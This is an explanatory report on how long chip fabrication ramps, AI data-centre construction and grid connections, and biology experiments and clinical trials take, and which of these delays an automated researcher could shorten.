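Halving the defect rate from 0.2 to 0.1 per square centimetre more than doubles the number of good large chips, so it adds more of them than a second fab of the same size would. In practice the gain is smaller, because companies can switch off the damaged part of a chip and sell the rest.

Engineers lower the defect rate by repeatedly running wafers through the fab, testing the chips, tracing faults to particular steps and changing a recipe or machine setting. A wafer of 2-nanometre chips typically takes 120 days to get through the fab. If testing, analysis and choosing a fix take another ten days, each round takes 130 days.

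| Wafers used | Days in the fab | Rounds a year with 10 days of analysis | Rounds a year with instant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal lots | 120 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Hot lots | 60 | 5.2 | 6.1 |

A ramp of one to two years therefore allows only about three to six full rounds with normal lots. Instant analysis would barely increase that number, although better analysis could help engineers fix more faults in each round.

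Engineers can learn faster than the table suggests. A fab starts new wafers every day, so many experiments can overlap. Engineers can also apply a fix to wafers that are already partway through production. If the fault is in the last 20 of 100 layers, they get the result after about 24 days instead of 120. Short loops, which run only part of the process, are even quicker.

Using more fabs can also help engineers improve the yield faster. TSMC planned to ramp its 2-nanometre process in five fabs during the first year, with a shared control system that lets engineers copy a successful fix from one fab to the others. Engineers get more data in each round from five fabs, though the rounds are no shorter. TSMC says the yield is improving faster than it did for 3-nanometre chips, even though the transistor is more complicated. It hasn't published the figures, so it is hard to tell how much the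 extra fabs contributed.

TSMC's ramp-up of 2-nanometre production has taken a year. Volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2025, but the process accounted for only 3% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce estimates output at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2026 and expects it to reach nearly 100,000 by the end of the year.

### Developing a new generation

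Developing a new process takes longer than improving an existing one during a ramp. Wei said in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, TSMC's 1.4-nanometre process, build the capacity and ramp it up. This includes the time to build a fab, so construction time shouldn't be added to it.

TSMC's A14 process shows how much remains to be done after the basic technology works. By July 2026, its test chips had reached close to 90% of their target performance, and a 256-megabit test memory had a yield close to 90%. But risk production, in which the fab makes early wafers before it has fully proved the process, starts only in 2027, and volume production in 2028. Customers need part of this time to design their chips, and TSMC now works with them at least two to three years ahead.

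Chipmakers don't always adopt new machines as soon as they can buy them. TSMC plans to start using EUV machines with stronger optics in 2030, later than some competitors, because its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects the technology to be mature and affordable by then.

Development of successive manufacturing processes overlaps, as it does for chip designs, so a new process arrives every two to three years. TSMC began selling 3-nanometre chips in 2023, started volume production of 2-nanometre chips in late 2025 and plans to introduce its 1.4-nanometre process, A14, in 2028. Lessons from 2-nanometre production can still improve A14's recipes, but probably came too late to change its basic design.

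The gain per round is also modest. At the same speed, A14 should use 25% to 30% less power than the 2-nanometre process, which allows 1.3 to 1.4 times as many calculations for the same electricity. By one estimate, software doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, so it would improve by a similar factor in about two months. The comparison is rough, since the chip figure is for electricity and the software figure is for training, but it suggests that software improves much faster than chips.

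### Terafab

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, is trying to do this much faster. In March 2026 he announced Terafab, a project by the two companies to make their own chips for AI, robots and data centres in space (Fortune, 2026). Construction of a research fab in Austin began in April, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas*. The main plant is planned for Grimes County, Texas, with an initial investment of $16.8 billion.

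Musk said on 20 October that Terafab was aiming for volume production by the third quarter of 2028 (Cherney, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*). He called the schedule "insanely fast" and put "big error bars" on it. The state of Texas announced the Grimes County plant in August 2026, so it would have about two years to reach volume production, compared with about three for TSMC's Taichung fab.

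Musk argues that Terafab doesn't have to repeat everything TSMC does. It plans to use 14A, a process that Intel is already developing and that he expects to be "fairly mature" by the time the plant scales up, according to *Musk Warns of Likely SpaceX Chip Shortage, Aims to Make GPUs In-House*. The Austin fab can handle a few thousand wafers a month, so engineers can try out ideas there before the main plant is ready. Musk also said that ASML and other suppliers had sped up their deliveries, but he didn't answer directly when an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines.

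If the suppliers are delivering equipment faster, money and urgency have already shortened one of the waits in building a fab. But unless ASML also builds more machines, Terafab gets its machines sooner only because another fab gets them later. That would help SpaceX and Tesla without increasing the world's supply of chips.

Wei replies that a fab takes more than equipment and money. In July he said that changing chipmakers is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven", because a customer has to understand the technology, try it on test chips and then help to prepare and ramp the capacity, which takes about five years. Intel's schedule partly supports him. Intel planned to start risk production of 14A in 2028 and high-volume manufacturing in 2029, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon’s Terafab Is Moving at “Light Speed”* (2026). To meet Musk's date with 14A, Terafab would have to reach volume before Intel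 planned to. The target may be easier than it sounds, though, because Musk described it on Tesla's earnings call as volume production of "some kind of useful chip", according to the Chinese account by 东方财富网, *马斯克：Terafab自研芯片工厂项目进展迅速* (2026).

TSMC may still join the project. Wei confirmed in October that the companies were discussing it, but insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared fab. *台積電法說》合作Terafab有譜？* (黃, 2026) reports that Musk has said his own companies will build and run Terafab and that TSMC could rent part of it. If TSMC ran the plant, Terafab would be much weaker evidence of how fast a newcomer can learn to make advanced chips.

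The first real evidence is due in May or June 2027, when Musk hopes to have a working SRAM test chip from Austin. His schedule then leaves 13 to 19 months to reach volume production. Rapidus, another newcomer, was still struggling with SRAM 16 months after its first working transistors.

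## How long does it take to build and power an AI data centre?

Finished chips are no use for research until they are in a building that can power and cool them. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but in the main markets a new grid connection takes more than four years. For many projects, the wait for electricity is longer than the construction.

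An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of server racks, tall cabinets that hold the chips close together so that they can exchange data quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans alone can't remove the heat this produces, so a liquid carries it from the chips to cooling machines outside the building, which release it.

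### From bare ground to working chips

A developer starts by finding a site, buying the land and applying for permits and electricity. Builders then clear the ground, lay foundations and put up the shell, which is the building without its computers. Other crews install transformers, backup generators and chillers (the cooling machines). Finally, technicians bring in the racks, connect them to a network and test everything together.

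At a large site these steps overlap, because each building is at a different stage. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings. The developer, Crusoe, began clearing land on 31 May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The first racks arrived in June 2025, while workers were still finishing Building 1, and the whole building was running by about 26 September. On that date Building 2 still had construction equipment around it, Building 3 had some of its chillers and Building 4 had a roof. The site also had five gas turbines, five more under construction, and an unfinished substation.

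All eight buildings were probably running by 1 November 2026, 29 months after the work began. If Crusoe had built them one after another, and each had taken 16 months like Building 1, the campus would have taken more than ten years. Overlapping the buildings increased throughput, but there is no clear sign that the later ones went up any faster. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* counts 12 months from the start of vertical construction to the announcement that Buildings 1 and 2 were operational. Crusoe planned to finish Buildings 3 and 4 in 12 months as well, starting in March 2025, but they took at least 14.

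### How Epoch times a data centre

Epoch AI combines satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures build time from the first visible land clearing or construction. It counts a site as operational at the first sign that it is drawing power, or when a finished building has its power and cooling equipment. Without better evidence, Epoch assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior and install the racks and network.

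Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction until an AI data centre reaches one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of total facility power, which includes cooling and lighting as well as the computers. One gigawatt is enough electricity for around a million American homes. The range rested on projections, because no AI data centre had reached a gigawatt when Epoch published it in November 2025.

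Several sites have since reached a gigawatt of facility power. The table compares Abilene with four others, using dates from Epoch's *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *Amazon Madison Mega Site*. The megawatts listed are IT power. To estimate when each site passed a gigawatt, IT power was multiplied by the usual ratios in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which are 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. The estimate for Abilene instead uses Epoch's figure of 147 MW per building.

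| Site | Start | First large block running | Months from start | One gigawatt | Months from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis (existing factory) | 24 April 2024 | 2 September 2024 (139 MW) | 4 | Not planned | – |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (beside an existing building) | 28 February 2025 | 19 October 2025 (239 MW) | 8 | April to June 2026 | 13–16 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 9 February 2024 | 23 June 2025 (398 MW) | 16 | March 2026 | 25 |
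| Abilene, Texas | 31 May 2024 | 26 September 2025 (103 MW) | 16 | November 2026 (estimate) | 29 |
| Madison, Mississippi | 2 October 2023 | 23 June 2025 | 21 | Not planned | – |

These sites included the world's three largest in late November 2026. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW of IT power, New Carlisle at 1,037 MW and Abilene at 824 MW.

A year earlier, Epoch had projected that New Carlisle would reach a gigawatt in January, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Each was roughly two to four months late. Meta's Prometheus was due to reach a gigawatt in May but had only 676 MW of IT power in late November, although Epoch had stopped counting some of its buildings in the meantime.

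The 150-day assumption also looks short. Building 4 at Abilene had a roof by 26 September 2025, but Epoch thinks it started running around 23 May 2026, almost eight months later. At New Carlisle, going from roof to operation took about seven and a half months for Building 11 and six for Building 16. Epoch now often adds time for commissioning, the final testing of the equipment. These dates are estimates, and Epoch sometimes infers one building's date from another's progress, so they aren't independent measurements.

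Satellite images can show chillers on the ground but not whether the chips inside a building are working. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four Abilene buildings as operational. Five days later, a post by Oracle, which owns the chips, implied that only two were. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it then moved the operational date for Buildings 3 and 4 from 1 April to late May, and for Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November. Its power estimates, which rely on counting fans, fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

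The dataset covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Epoch includes a planned site only if construction has begun and the site has a good chance of being finished. Failed and stalled projects are therefore under-represented. Latitude Media reports that Sightline Climate found 26% of 110 projects due in 2025 were late. JLL, a property company, found delays of three months or more at over half of that year's projects, according to Facilities Management Advisor.

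Sightline's forecast for 2026 is more controversial. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline warned up to half of the year's projects could be delayed, because 11 GW of the planned capacity showed no sign of construction and a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. SemiAnalysis replied that Sightline had missed most of the construction, since it counted about 5 GW under way in the United States and the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that. The objection undermines the forecast for 2026 but doesn't account for the delays in 2025.

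### What 122 days leaves out

Colossus 1, the first large data centre of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has the best-known building time in the industry. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the filing for its stock-market listing, xAI brought about 100,000 chips online at Colossus 1 in 122 days. The filing gives no start or end date. Epoch counts 131 days from the first work on the site to the day 100,000 chips were running, so the filing's figure seems about right for bringing that many chips online.

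It leaves out the time needed to construct the building, which already existed. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a less reliable account, says a holding company bought the former Electrolux factory in December 2023. The factory had floors strong enough for server racks and an industrial electricity supply. The project took about nine months from the purchase.

The 122 days also leave out most of the wait for the grid. By the same account, the regional power authority approved the first phase of grid supply eleven months after the purchase, around November 2024, when the chips had been running for two months. SpaceX says on-site generation supplied almost all the power needed to bring its two Colossus sites online. Epoch lists a July 2025 permit for the gas turbines, issued ten months after the 100,000 chips started running. A third substation appeared to be connected only in February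 2026. The count also excludes the time factories spent making the chips and turbines.

SpaceX claims an even shorter time, 91 days, for the first 110,000 processors at Colossus 2. Epoch counts 233 days for the same cluster, and Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* quotes SemiAnalysis's figure of six months. If the cluster came online on 19 October 2025, as Epoch believes, SpaceX's 91 days began around 20 July, almost five months after the land clearing. That period probably covers installing the computers and little of the construction. xAI also had a building to start with, because its purchase included a warehouse, according to Baxtel's *xAI*.

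SpaceX compares its times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data centre built on bare ground. Building 1 at Abilene is a more useful comparison, since it is almost exactly that size and took 16 months. Colossus 2 had more than twice as much power running in half that time. Part of the difference is that xAI started with an existing building, and much of the rest is probably that it installed its own power plant.

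A company that needs computing power urgently can skip construction by renting. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, with access to more than 300 MW within the month. The lead time was a few weeks, but the deal did not increase the world's total computing power.

### Why power takes four years

Time to power is the wait between requesting electricity for a site and receiving it. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) puts the American average at four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. Building a data centre's shell takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets.

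The four-year figure comes from JLL and covers only "primary data center markets", where most developers want to build, rather than the whole country. JLL says the average wait in those markets exceeds four years. Area Development cites a lower estimate of two to four years in core markets, from the property company CBRE. In Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, a 100 MW connection takes seven years on average.

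While a data centre waits for a grid connection, the utility studies whether its lines can carry the extra load and plans any upgrades. It then orders equipment, builds the lines and substation, and gets regulators' approval. Much of this depends on other companies and other customers' requests, but a developer can start on the building's shell as soon as it has land, permits and a contractor.

Utilities also have to handle far more requests. A large data centre used to need about 50 MW, according to Cleanview, and new ones need 20 to 40 times as much computing power at one site. Large customers in Texas were asking for about 410 GW in April 2026, roughly five times the grid's generating capacity. Not all of these projects can be real, but utilities still have to work out which ones are.

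Even after the studies, the equipment may take years to arrive. Lovely gives a wait of two to four years for a large transformer, which changes the voltage between the power line and the site. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* gives 128 to 144 weeks for transformers, which is within that range, and 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that controls and isolates circuits.

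Because a developer can build while it waits for power, the two times don't add up. If both start on the same day, then roughly

time to operation = the longer of (construction + fit-out) and (time to power)

If the shell takes 21 months and fitting out takes five, the building is ready after 26 months. If power takes 48 months to arrive, the building stands idle for 22 months, and constructing it twice as fast would only lengthen the wait. If power takes 12 months, constructing the building twice as fast brings the opening forward by 13 months. The formula ignores the final tests, which need electricity, but it shows why developers now choose sites mainly by how soon they can get power.

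Epoch's sites can open within two years, even though the average grid connection takes four, because their developers looked for places with power available and Epoch starts counting only when the ground is cleared. Abilene already had a 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024. WhatJobs' *Inside Amazon's Indiana AI Megaproject* dates the start of the site search for New Carlisle to late 2022, about two and a half years before the first seven buildings were running. Epoch counts 16 months, and DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), which starts from September 2024, gives seven months.

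### Building a private power plant

The main alternative to a grid connection is to generate electricity on site, usually from natural gas. In Texas, approval can be quick. Crusoe applied for a permit for a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene in 2024 and received it six days later.

The turbines were harder to get. The most efficient gas plants use combined-cycle turbines, which had lead times of up to seven years by 2026, according to a Cleanview report that year. In December 2024, Crusoe instead ordered ten turbines derived from aircraft engines. Five were in place by late September 2025, and the plant looked complete in March 2026, about 15 months after the order and almost as long as Building 1 took. The old substation was large enough for the first two buildings, so it isn't clear that the gas plant helped them open sooner.

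Other developers also turned to aircraft-derived turbines, and lead times for those grew too. Vantage, which is building another Stargate site in Texas, ordered more than 670 piston engines to generate 2.58 GW. The developer of a site in New Mexico plans to use 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which had mostly powered single commercial buildings before.

Permits take much longer outside Texas. New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline to the fuel-cell site in March 2026. In New Jersey, a developer building for Microsoft secured 400 MW of ship engines but repeatedly failed to get a "minor" air permit, and a "major" one would take years. In Memphis, xAI faced legal challenges from environmental groups for running turbines without permits, according to Baxtel. For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

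A private power plant is also expensive and can be less reliable. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of the company's buildings and gas plants at $19.2 billion per gigawatt. A building with a power supply but no chips usually costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. During its first winter, the Abilene site went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

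On-site power has a mixed record for speed so far. Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt in about half the time Abilene needed, but New Carlisle, which runs on grid power, reached a gigawatt before either of them. In April, Epoch also projected that both the gas-powered and the grid-powered Stargate sites then under construction would finish in late 2028, although the gas-powered sites are mostly larger. Many developers cannot get a grid connection, so without a gas plant they may have to wait several years for a data centre.

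### What an automated researcher could shorten

| Wait | Start and end | Duration | Date of the figure | Main kind of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection, main markets | Request to delivery of power | More than 4 years | 2026 | Queueing and permission |
| Large transformer | Order to delivery | 2–4 years | 2026 | Queueing |
| Combined-cycle turbine | Order to delivery | Up to 7 years | 2026 | Queueing |
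| Air permit for a gas plant, Texas | Application to approval | 6 days | 2024 | Permission |
| Shell | Start to completed shell | 18–24 months | 2026 | Physical processing |
| Racks and network, Abilene Building 1 | First racks to full operation | About 3 months | 2025 | Physical processing |

Little of the time it takes to build a data centre is spent on thinking. An automated researcher could produce a design in hours, but Amazon and Crusoe already repeat the same building many times, so most buildings need little new design. It could also write permit applications sooner and with fewer mistakes, which would help most where officials keep sending documents back. The difference between the six days in Texas and the years in New Jersey comes from law and local opposition, which better paperwork wouldn't change.

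Better scheduling looks more promising. JLL reports that equipment takes an average of 33 weeks to arrive and that developers order up to 24 months ahead, yet most projects in 2025 were at least three months late. An AI system that tracked every supplier and changed the order of work when a delivery slipped might recover some of the lost time. If it had saved three months on Building 1 at Abilene, the building would have taken 13 months instead of 16, a speedup of 1.2.

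Grid studies are probably where AI could save the most time, because they are mainly calculation and judgement. There are no good figures for how much of the four years they take. If they took one year, instant studies would cut the wait to three years, provided the utility could order its transformers a year earlier and the factory had room for them. AI could also make the queue worse. If developers can prepare a connection request for almost nothing, they will send more of them, and the utility's engineers will have more speculative projects to sort through.

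Some sites could avoid waiting for new power lines by using existing ones and drawing less power when demand peaks. Grids are built to meet those few hours of peak demand, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. Epoch describes arrangements in which a data centre cuts its consumption sharply for 1% to 5% of the time in return for power it couldn't otherwise get. An AI system could decide which jobs to pause and when to use batteries. The utility still has to agree, and the owner has to accept that expensive chips will occasionally stand idle.

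Limited factory capacity and labour also cause delays. The three main makers of combined-cycle turbines lost money when a gas boom collapsed in the early 2000s, and they have said they don't plan to expand production much. More convincing demand forecasts might persuade them to expand, but they would then have to build and staff the extra capacity. Construction workers are scarce too. About 3,000 people were on site at Abilene in July 2025 and work was already going on around the clock, so Crusoe couldn't have saved time by adding a night shift.

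Air-pollution law also limits how much a data centre can run the diesel generators it keeps on site as backup. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year needs a major permit, and the generators for a gigawatt site could emit that much within a few hours of operation.

At New Carlisle, Buildings 1 to 16 took 22 months from foundations to operation. Epoch expects Buildings 19 to 32, whose foundations were visible in May 2026, to take just as long and open in March 2028.

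## How long does one round of a biology experiment take, and what sets the pace?

A biology laboratory has to wait for organisms to grow. One round of experiments takes a few weeks for an enzyme produced in bacteria and several months for many studies in mice. A typical late-stage trial in people takes about two years.

Biologists who engineer proteins or cells work in design-build-test-learn cycles. *Designer Enzymes*, a 2026 review, describes this cycle for enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. A team decides what most limits an enzyme and chooses changes to make (design), produces the changed versions (build), measures how well they work (test) and uses the results to plan the next round (learn).

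### Improving an enzyme in 18 working days

Suppose a team wants a better enzyme for breaking down PET, the plastic in drinks bottles. It first chooses which parts of the protein to change, and software can help. *Of Revolutions and Roadblocks*, a 2025 review, describes a neural network called MutCompute that finds building blocks in a protein that don't suit their surroundings. The changes it suggested made one PET-degrading enzyme more active at ordinary temperatures.

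The team then orders a gene for each variant. When the DNA arrives, technicians join each gene to a plasmid, a ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and put the plasmids into *E. coli*. They spread the bacteria on plates, where each cell with a plasmid grows into a colony overnight. They pick some colonies, grow them for another night and send samples to a sequencing service to check the genes. They grow the bacteria that have the correct genes in larger flasks, switch on production of the enzyme, break the cells open and purify it. Finally, they mix each variant with plastic and measure how much of the plastic breaks down.

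The table gives a plausible timetable. The DNA delivery time comes from suppliers, and the other durations are assumptions for a well-run laboratory.

| Step | Start and end | Working days | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Last results to DNA order | 3 | Thinking |
| DNA | Order to arrival | 4 | Delivery |
| Assembly | Arrival to bacteria on plates | 1 | Physical processing |
| Growth and checking | Plates to bacteria with the correct gene | 3 | Physical processing (2), delivery (1) |
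| Production and purification | Correct bacteria to pure enzyme | 3 | Physical processing |
| Measurement | Pure enzyme to raw data | 2 | Queueing (1), physical processing (1) |
| Analysis | Raw data to conclusions | 2 | Thinking |
| Total | Last results to new conclusions | 18 | |

Design and analysis take five of the 18 days, queueing one, physical processing seven and delivery five. If design and analysis were instant, a round would still take 13 days, which is 1.4 times as fast. In a year of 260 working days, the team could complete 20 rounds instead of 14.

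Changing the method can save more time than thinking faster. By Amdahl's law, which *Bridging the Gap* applied to this cycle in 2015, a given speedup saves the most time in the longest stage. In the enzyme example, the longest stretch is the seven days from assembly to pure enzyme. The team might replace those seven days with a one-day cell-free reaction, in which DNA is added directly to an extract of broken cells that can still make proteins. The round would then take 12 days, or seven if thinking took no time. But cell-free reactions usually make only a little protein, and they don't show how well living bacteria would produce the enzyme.

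Enzyme projects typically need several rounds of screening, according to *Of Revolutions and Roadblocks*. Three rounds of 18 working days each take 54 days. If the thinking were instant, they would take 39 days. If better designs also made the third round unnecessary, the project would take 26 days. *Optimizing the strain engineering process for industrial-scale production of bio-based molecules* recommends reducing both the number of cycles and the length of each one.

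### Waiting for DNA

Twist Bioscience's product page *Gene Synthesis* advertises shipping of gene fragments in two to four business days. IDT's *eBlocks Gene Fragments* lists one to three days for fragments of 300 to 1,500 bases, the letters of DNA. GENEWIZ's *Gene Fragments* lists shipping in as little as one day, but only for fragments of up to 500 bases, which are too short to encode most enzymes. These times exclude delivery. The example allows three days at the supplier and one in transit.

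Suppliers also sell genes that they have already put into a plasmid and checked. Twist takes four to seven business days for an express order, ten for a standard one and 15 for a complicated sequence. Shipping takes another day, and the laboratory needs about one more to put the plasmid into bacteria. An express order therefore takes six to nine days in total, so it saves a lot of work but not necessarily any time compared with ordering fragments and doing the assembly and checking in-house, which takes eight.

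The checking is worthwhile because fragments contain mistakes. Twist's have about one error per 7,500 bases, so the chance that a copy of a 900-base gene is perfect is

e^(−900/7,500) ≈ 89%

If technicians check two colonies per variant, both will be wrong only about 1% of the time.

Delivery times for synthetic DNA have barely changed in recent years. In November 2023, Twist Bioscience already offered DNA fragments in as little as two business days and standard cloned genes in as little as ten. The fastest express order now takes four days, down from five.

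Large DNA orders can take much longer. In a 2020 project to make bacteria produce ingredients for new materials, scientists ordered 136 pieces of DNA with about 200,000 bases in total. Design took ten days, DNA delivery took 30 and testing the enzymes took five, according to *Rapid prototyping of microbial production strains for the biomanufacture of potential materials*. Instant design would have cut the total from 45 days to 35, while DNA delivery in ten days would have cut it to 25.

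### Why cells set the pace

Once the DNA is inside a cell, the experiment can't go faster than the cell divides. If a population doubles every T hours, the time it needs to grow from N₀ cells to N is

t = T × log₂(N/N₀)

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so a single cell needs about 20 to become a million. The table uses textbook doubling times under good conditions.

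| Cells | Doubling time | Thousandfold growth | One cell to a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacteria | 20 minutes | 3.3 hours | 6.7 hours |
| Baker's yeast | 90 minutes | 15 hours | 30 hours |
| Typical human cell line | 24 hours | 10 days | 20 days |

Real cultures take longer, because cells need time to recover after a transfer and grow more slowly when crowded. Bacteria still do most of their growing overnight, outside working hours, but a team has to wait a week or more for human cells to grow.

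A laboratory can save time by growing cells in advance and keeping large frozen stocks. Starting with ten times as many cells saves 3.3 doublings, which is about an hour for *E. coli* and more than three days for human cells. Large stocks don't help when scientists edit a gene and need a culture in which every cell carries the same edit, because they usually have to grow that culture from a single cell.

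### From test tubes to animals

Results from a fast system don't always hold in a slower one. *Designer Enzymes* recommends starting with purified enzymes and simple test materials, then moving to more realistic conditions in later rounds. Drug developers similarly move from cells to animals, then to people, and each move makes a round longer.

| System | Duration of one round or stage | What sets the pace |
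|---|---|---|
| Cell-free reaction | Hours, from adding DNA to measurable protein | Chemical reactions |
| Bacteria | Overnight, from single cell to visible colony | Cell division |
| Yeast | 2–3 days, from single cell to visible colony | Cell division |
| Human cell line | About 10 days for thousandfold growth | Cell division |
| Organoid | Weeks to many months, from stem cells to mature tissue | Differentiation |
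| Mouse | About 10 weeks, from conception to breeding age | Gestation and growth |
| Rhesus macaque | About 4 years, from conception to breeding age | Gestation and growth |
| Human trial | 7.5 months for phase 1 and about 23 for phases 2 and 3, from start to main results (medians, 2025) | Recruitment, disease progression and follow-up |

The trial durations come from an analysis described below, and the rest are textbook values. An organoid is a small piece of tissue, grown from stem cells, that imitates part of an organ. Its cells have to specialise in roughly the same order as in an embryo. Brain organoids can need months to form the later cell types, and starting with more stem cells doesn't speed this up.

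Mice are pregnant for about three weeks, and their young can breed at six to eight weeks old. If an experiment needs two generations of mice, the team therefore waits about 20 weeks before it can study the adults. If the team also spends two weeks thinking, eliminating those two weeks makes the round only 1.1 times faster. Studies of ageing are slower still, because laboratory mice live for two to three years. A team can save much of that time by buying mice that someone else has already raised to old age.

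Animal studies for a drug or vaccine involve more than one such round. For a traditional vaccine, tests in cells and then in animals take 18 to 30 months, according to *COVID-19 vaccines*, a review from the pandemic. That range includes planning, waiting for animals and analysing results, so the biology alone would take less time.

### Trials in people

A new drug usually goes through three phases of human trials, which the US Food and Drug Administration describes in its guide *Step 3*. Phase 1 tests safety in 20 to 100 people over several months. Phase 2 looks for benefits and side effects in up to several hundred people and takes up to two years. Phase 3 tests the drug's effectiveness in 300 to 3,000 people and takes one to four years.

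In *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models*, Cho, Xu and colleagues (2025) compiled the durations of 90,366 trials. Where the database gave no duration, they used the time from the start of the trial to primary completion, when researchers have collected the data for their main question.

| Phase | Median, all trials (months) | Mean, all trials (months) | Mean, cancer (months) | Mean, vaccines (months) |
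|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 39.4 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 23.3 | 30.2 | 45.2 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 30.2 | 58.6 | 14.8 |

Phase 3 trials look no longer than phase 2 trials because the two phases cover different mixes of diseases. Cancer trials are long, and many cancer drugs reach phase 2 but go no further. Among cancer drugs alone, phase 3 trials take over a year longer than phase 2 trials.

The three means add up to 6.4 years, but the whole process takes longer. Clinical development, which IQVIA counts from the start of phase 1 to approval, took ten years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written by an executive at IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drugmakers. Most of the difference comes from waits between trials and at the regulator. IQVIA's *Global trends in R&D 2025* (2025) put the gaps between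 trials at 17 months in 2024, and its *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that they had grown by three months. Adding about 20 months of gaps and 11 months for the regulator's review brings the total to nine years. The remaining year isn't surprising, because the drugs that reach approval aren't an average sample of those that enter trials.

### Recruitment and follow-up

A trial with a fixed follow-up period lasts roughly

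trial time = recruitment + follow-up of the last participant + final analysis

*PROMISE*, the plan for a British trial, shows how long each part can take. The trial tests whether gut bacteria from healthy donors help people with cirrhosis, a severe scarring of the liver. Recruitment began in June 2023 and should take about 43 months. Each participant stays in the trial for 24 months, so the last one should finish about 67 months after the first joined. The team has set aside six months at the end for analysis and reporting. Recruiting everyone on the first day would therefore save about 43 months, compared with at most six from making analysis and reporting instant.

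Recruitment is most like queueing, except that the trial waits for suitable patients. Adding hospitals can shorten recruitment, and AI could search medical records for people who qualify. If twice as many hospitals each recruited at the same rate, the British trial would take about 46 months instead of 67. However, patients still have to agree to take part, and there may be too few people with a rare disease.

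Across the industry, recruitment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials. The increase may not mean much, because IQVIA's report from the previous year gave 15.9 months for 2024. By any of these figures, recruitment takes about half as long as the average phase 2 or phase 3 trial in the data from Cho and colleagues.

How long researchers need to follow patients depends on the disease. In completed phase 3 trials for newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, they followed patients for a median of about 3.5 years, according to *Follow up duration of phase III Multiple Myeloma Clinical Trials*. Even this is too short, according to the review, because patients now often live much longer and some harms appear late. Better treatments can therefore make the next trial slower. Researchers get an answer sooner if they measure when the cancer returns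 instead of when patients die, but delaying the cancer's return doesn't always lengthen patients' lives.

Trials of Alzheimer's drugs have become longer too. *The Evolution of Randomized Clinical Trial Designs to Assess Therapeutics* examined 203 of them and found that the average length rose from 21 weeks in 1992–94 to 58 weeks in 2022–24, while the average number of participants grew from 220 to 569. One likely reason is that many newer drugs are meant to slow the disease, and a slower decline takes longer to detect than an improvement in symptoms.

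### Gaps and permission

The FDA has 30 days to review an application before a first trial in people can start. It normally takes 10 to 12 months to decide whether to approve the finished drug, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). In June 2025 the agency announced a pilot that aimed to cut this decision to one or two months for selected drugs. It gave vouchers for the faster review to 22 drugs and had approved 12 of them by November 2026, several at least eight months sooner than usual. Reuters then reported that the FDA had shelved the pilot, but the health department denies this. Even if the pilot became permanent and covered every drug, saving nine or ten months would make a ten-year programme only about 1.1 times faster.

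More time could be saved in the waits before and between trials. The FDA explained in April 2026 that each phase usually runs as a separate study with its own plan, so development stops when one phase ends and resumes when the next is ready. Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026) reports that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said 45% of the time between phase 1 and the application for approval was "dead time" spent on paperwork and other administration. Removing all of it would make that part of the process 1.8 times faster.

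Makary was promoting a plan to reduce the dead time, and his figure is hard to reconcile with IQVIA's. If the whole period lasts about nine years, 45% of it is about four years, more than twice IQVIA's 20 months of gaps between trials. He may have included administrative delays within trials, such as the time hospitals take to send in their data. AI could do much of this paperwork, but managers would still have to decide whether to pay for the next phase.

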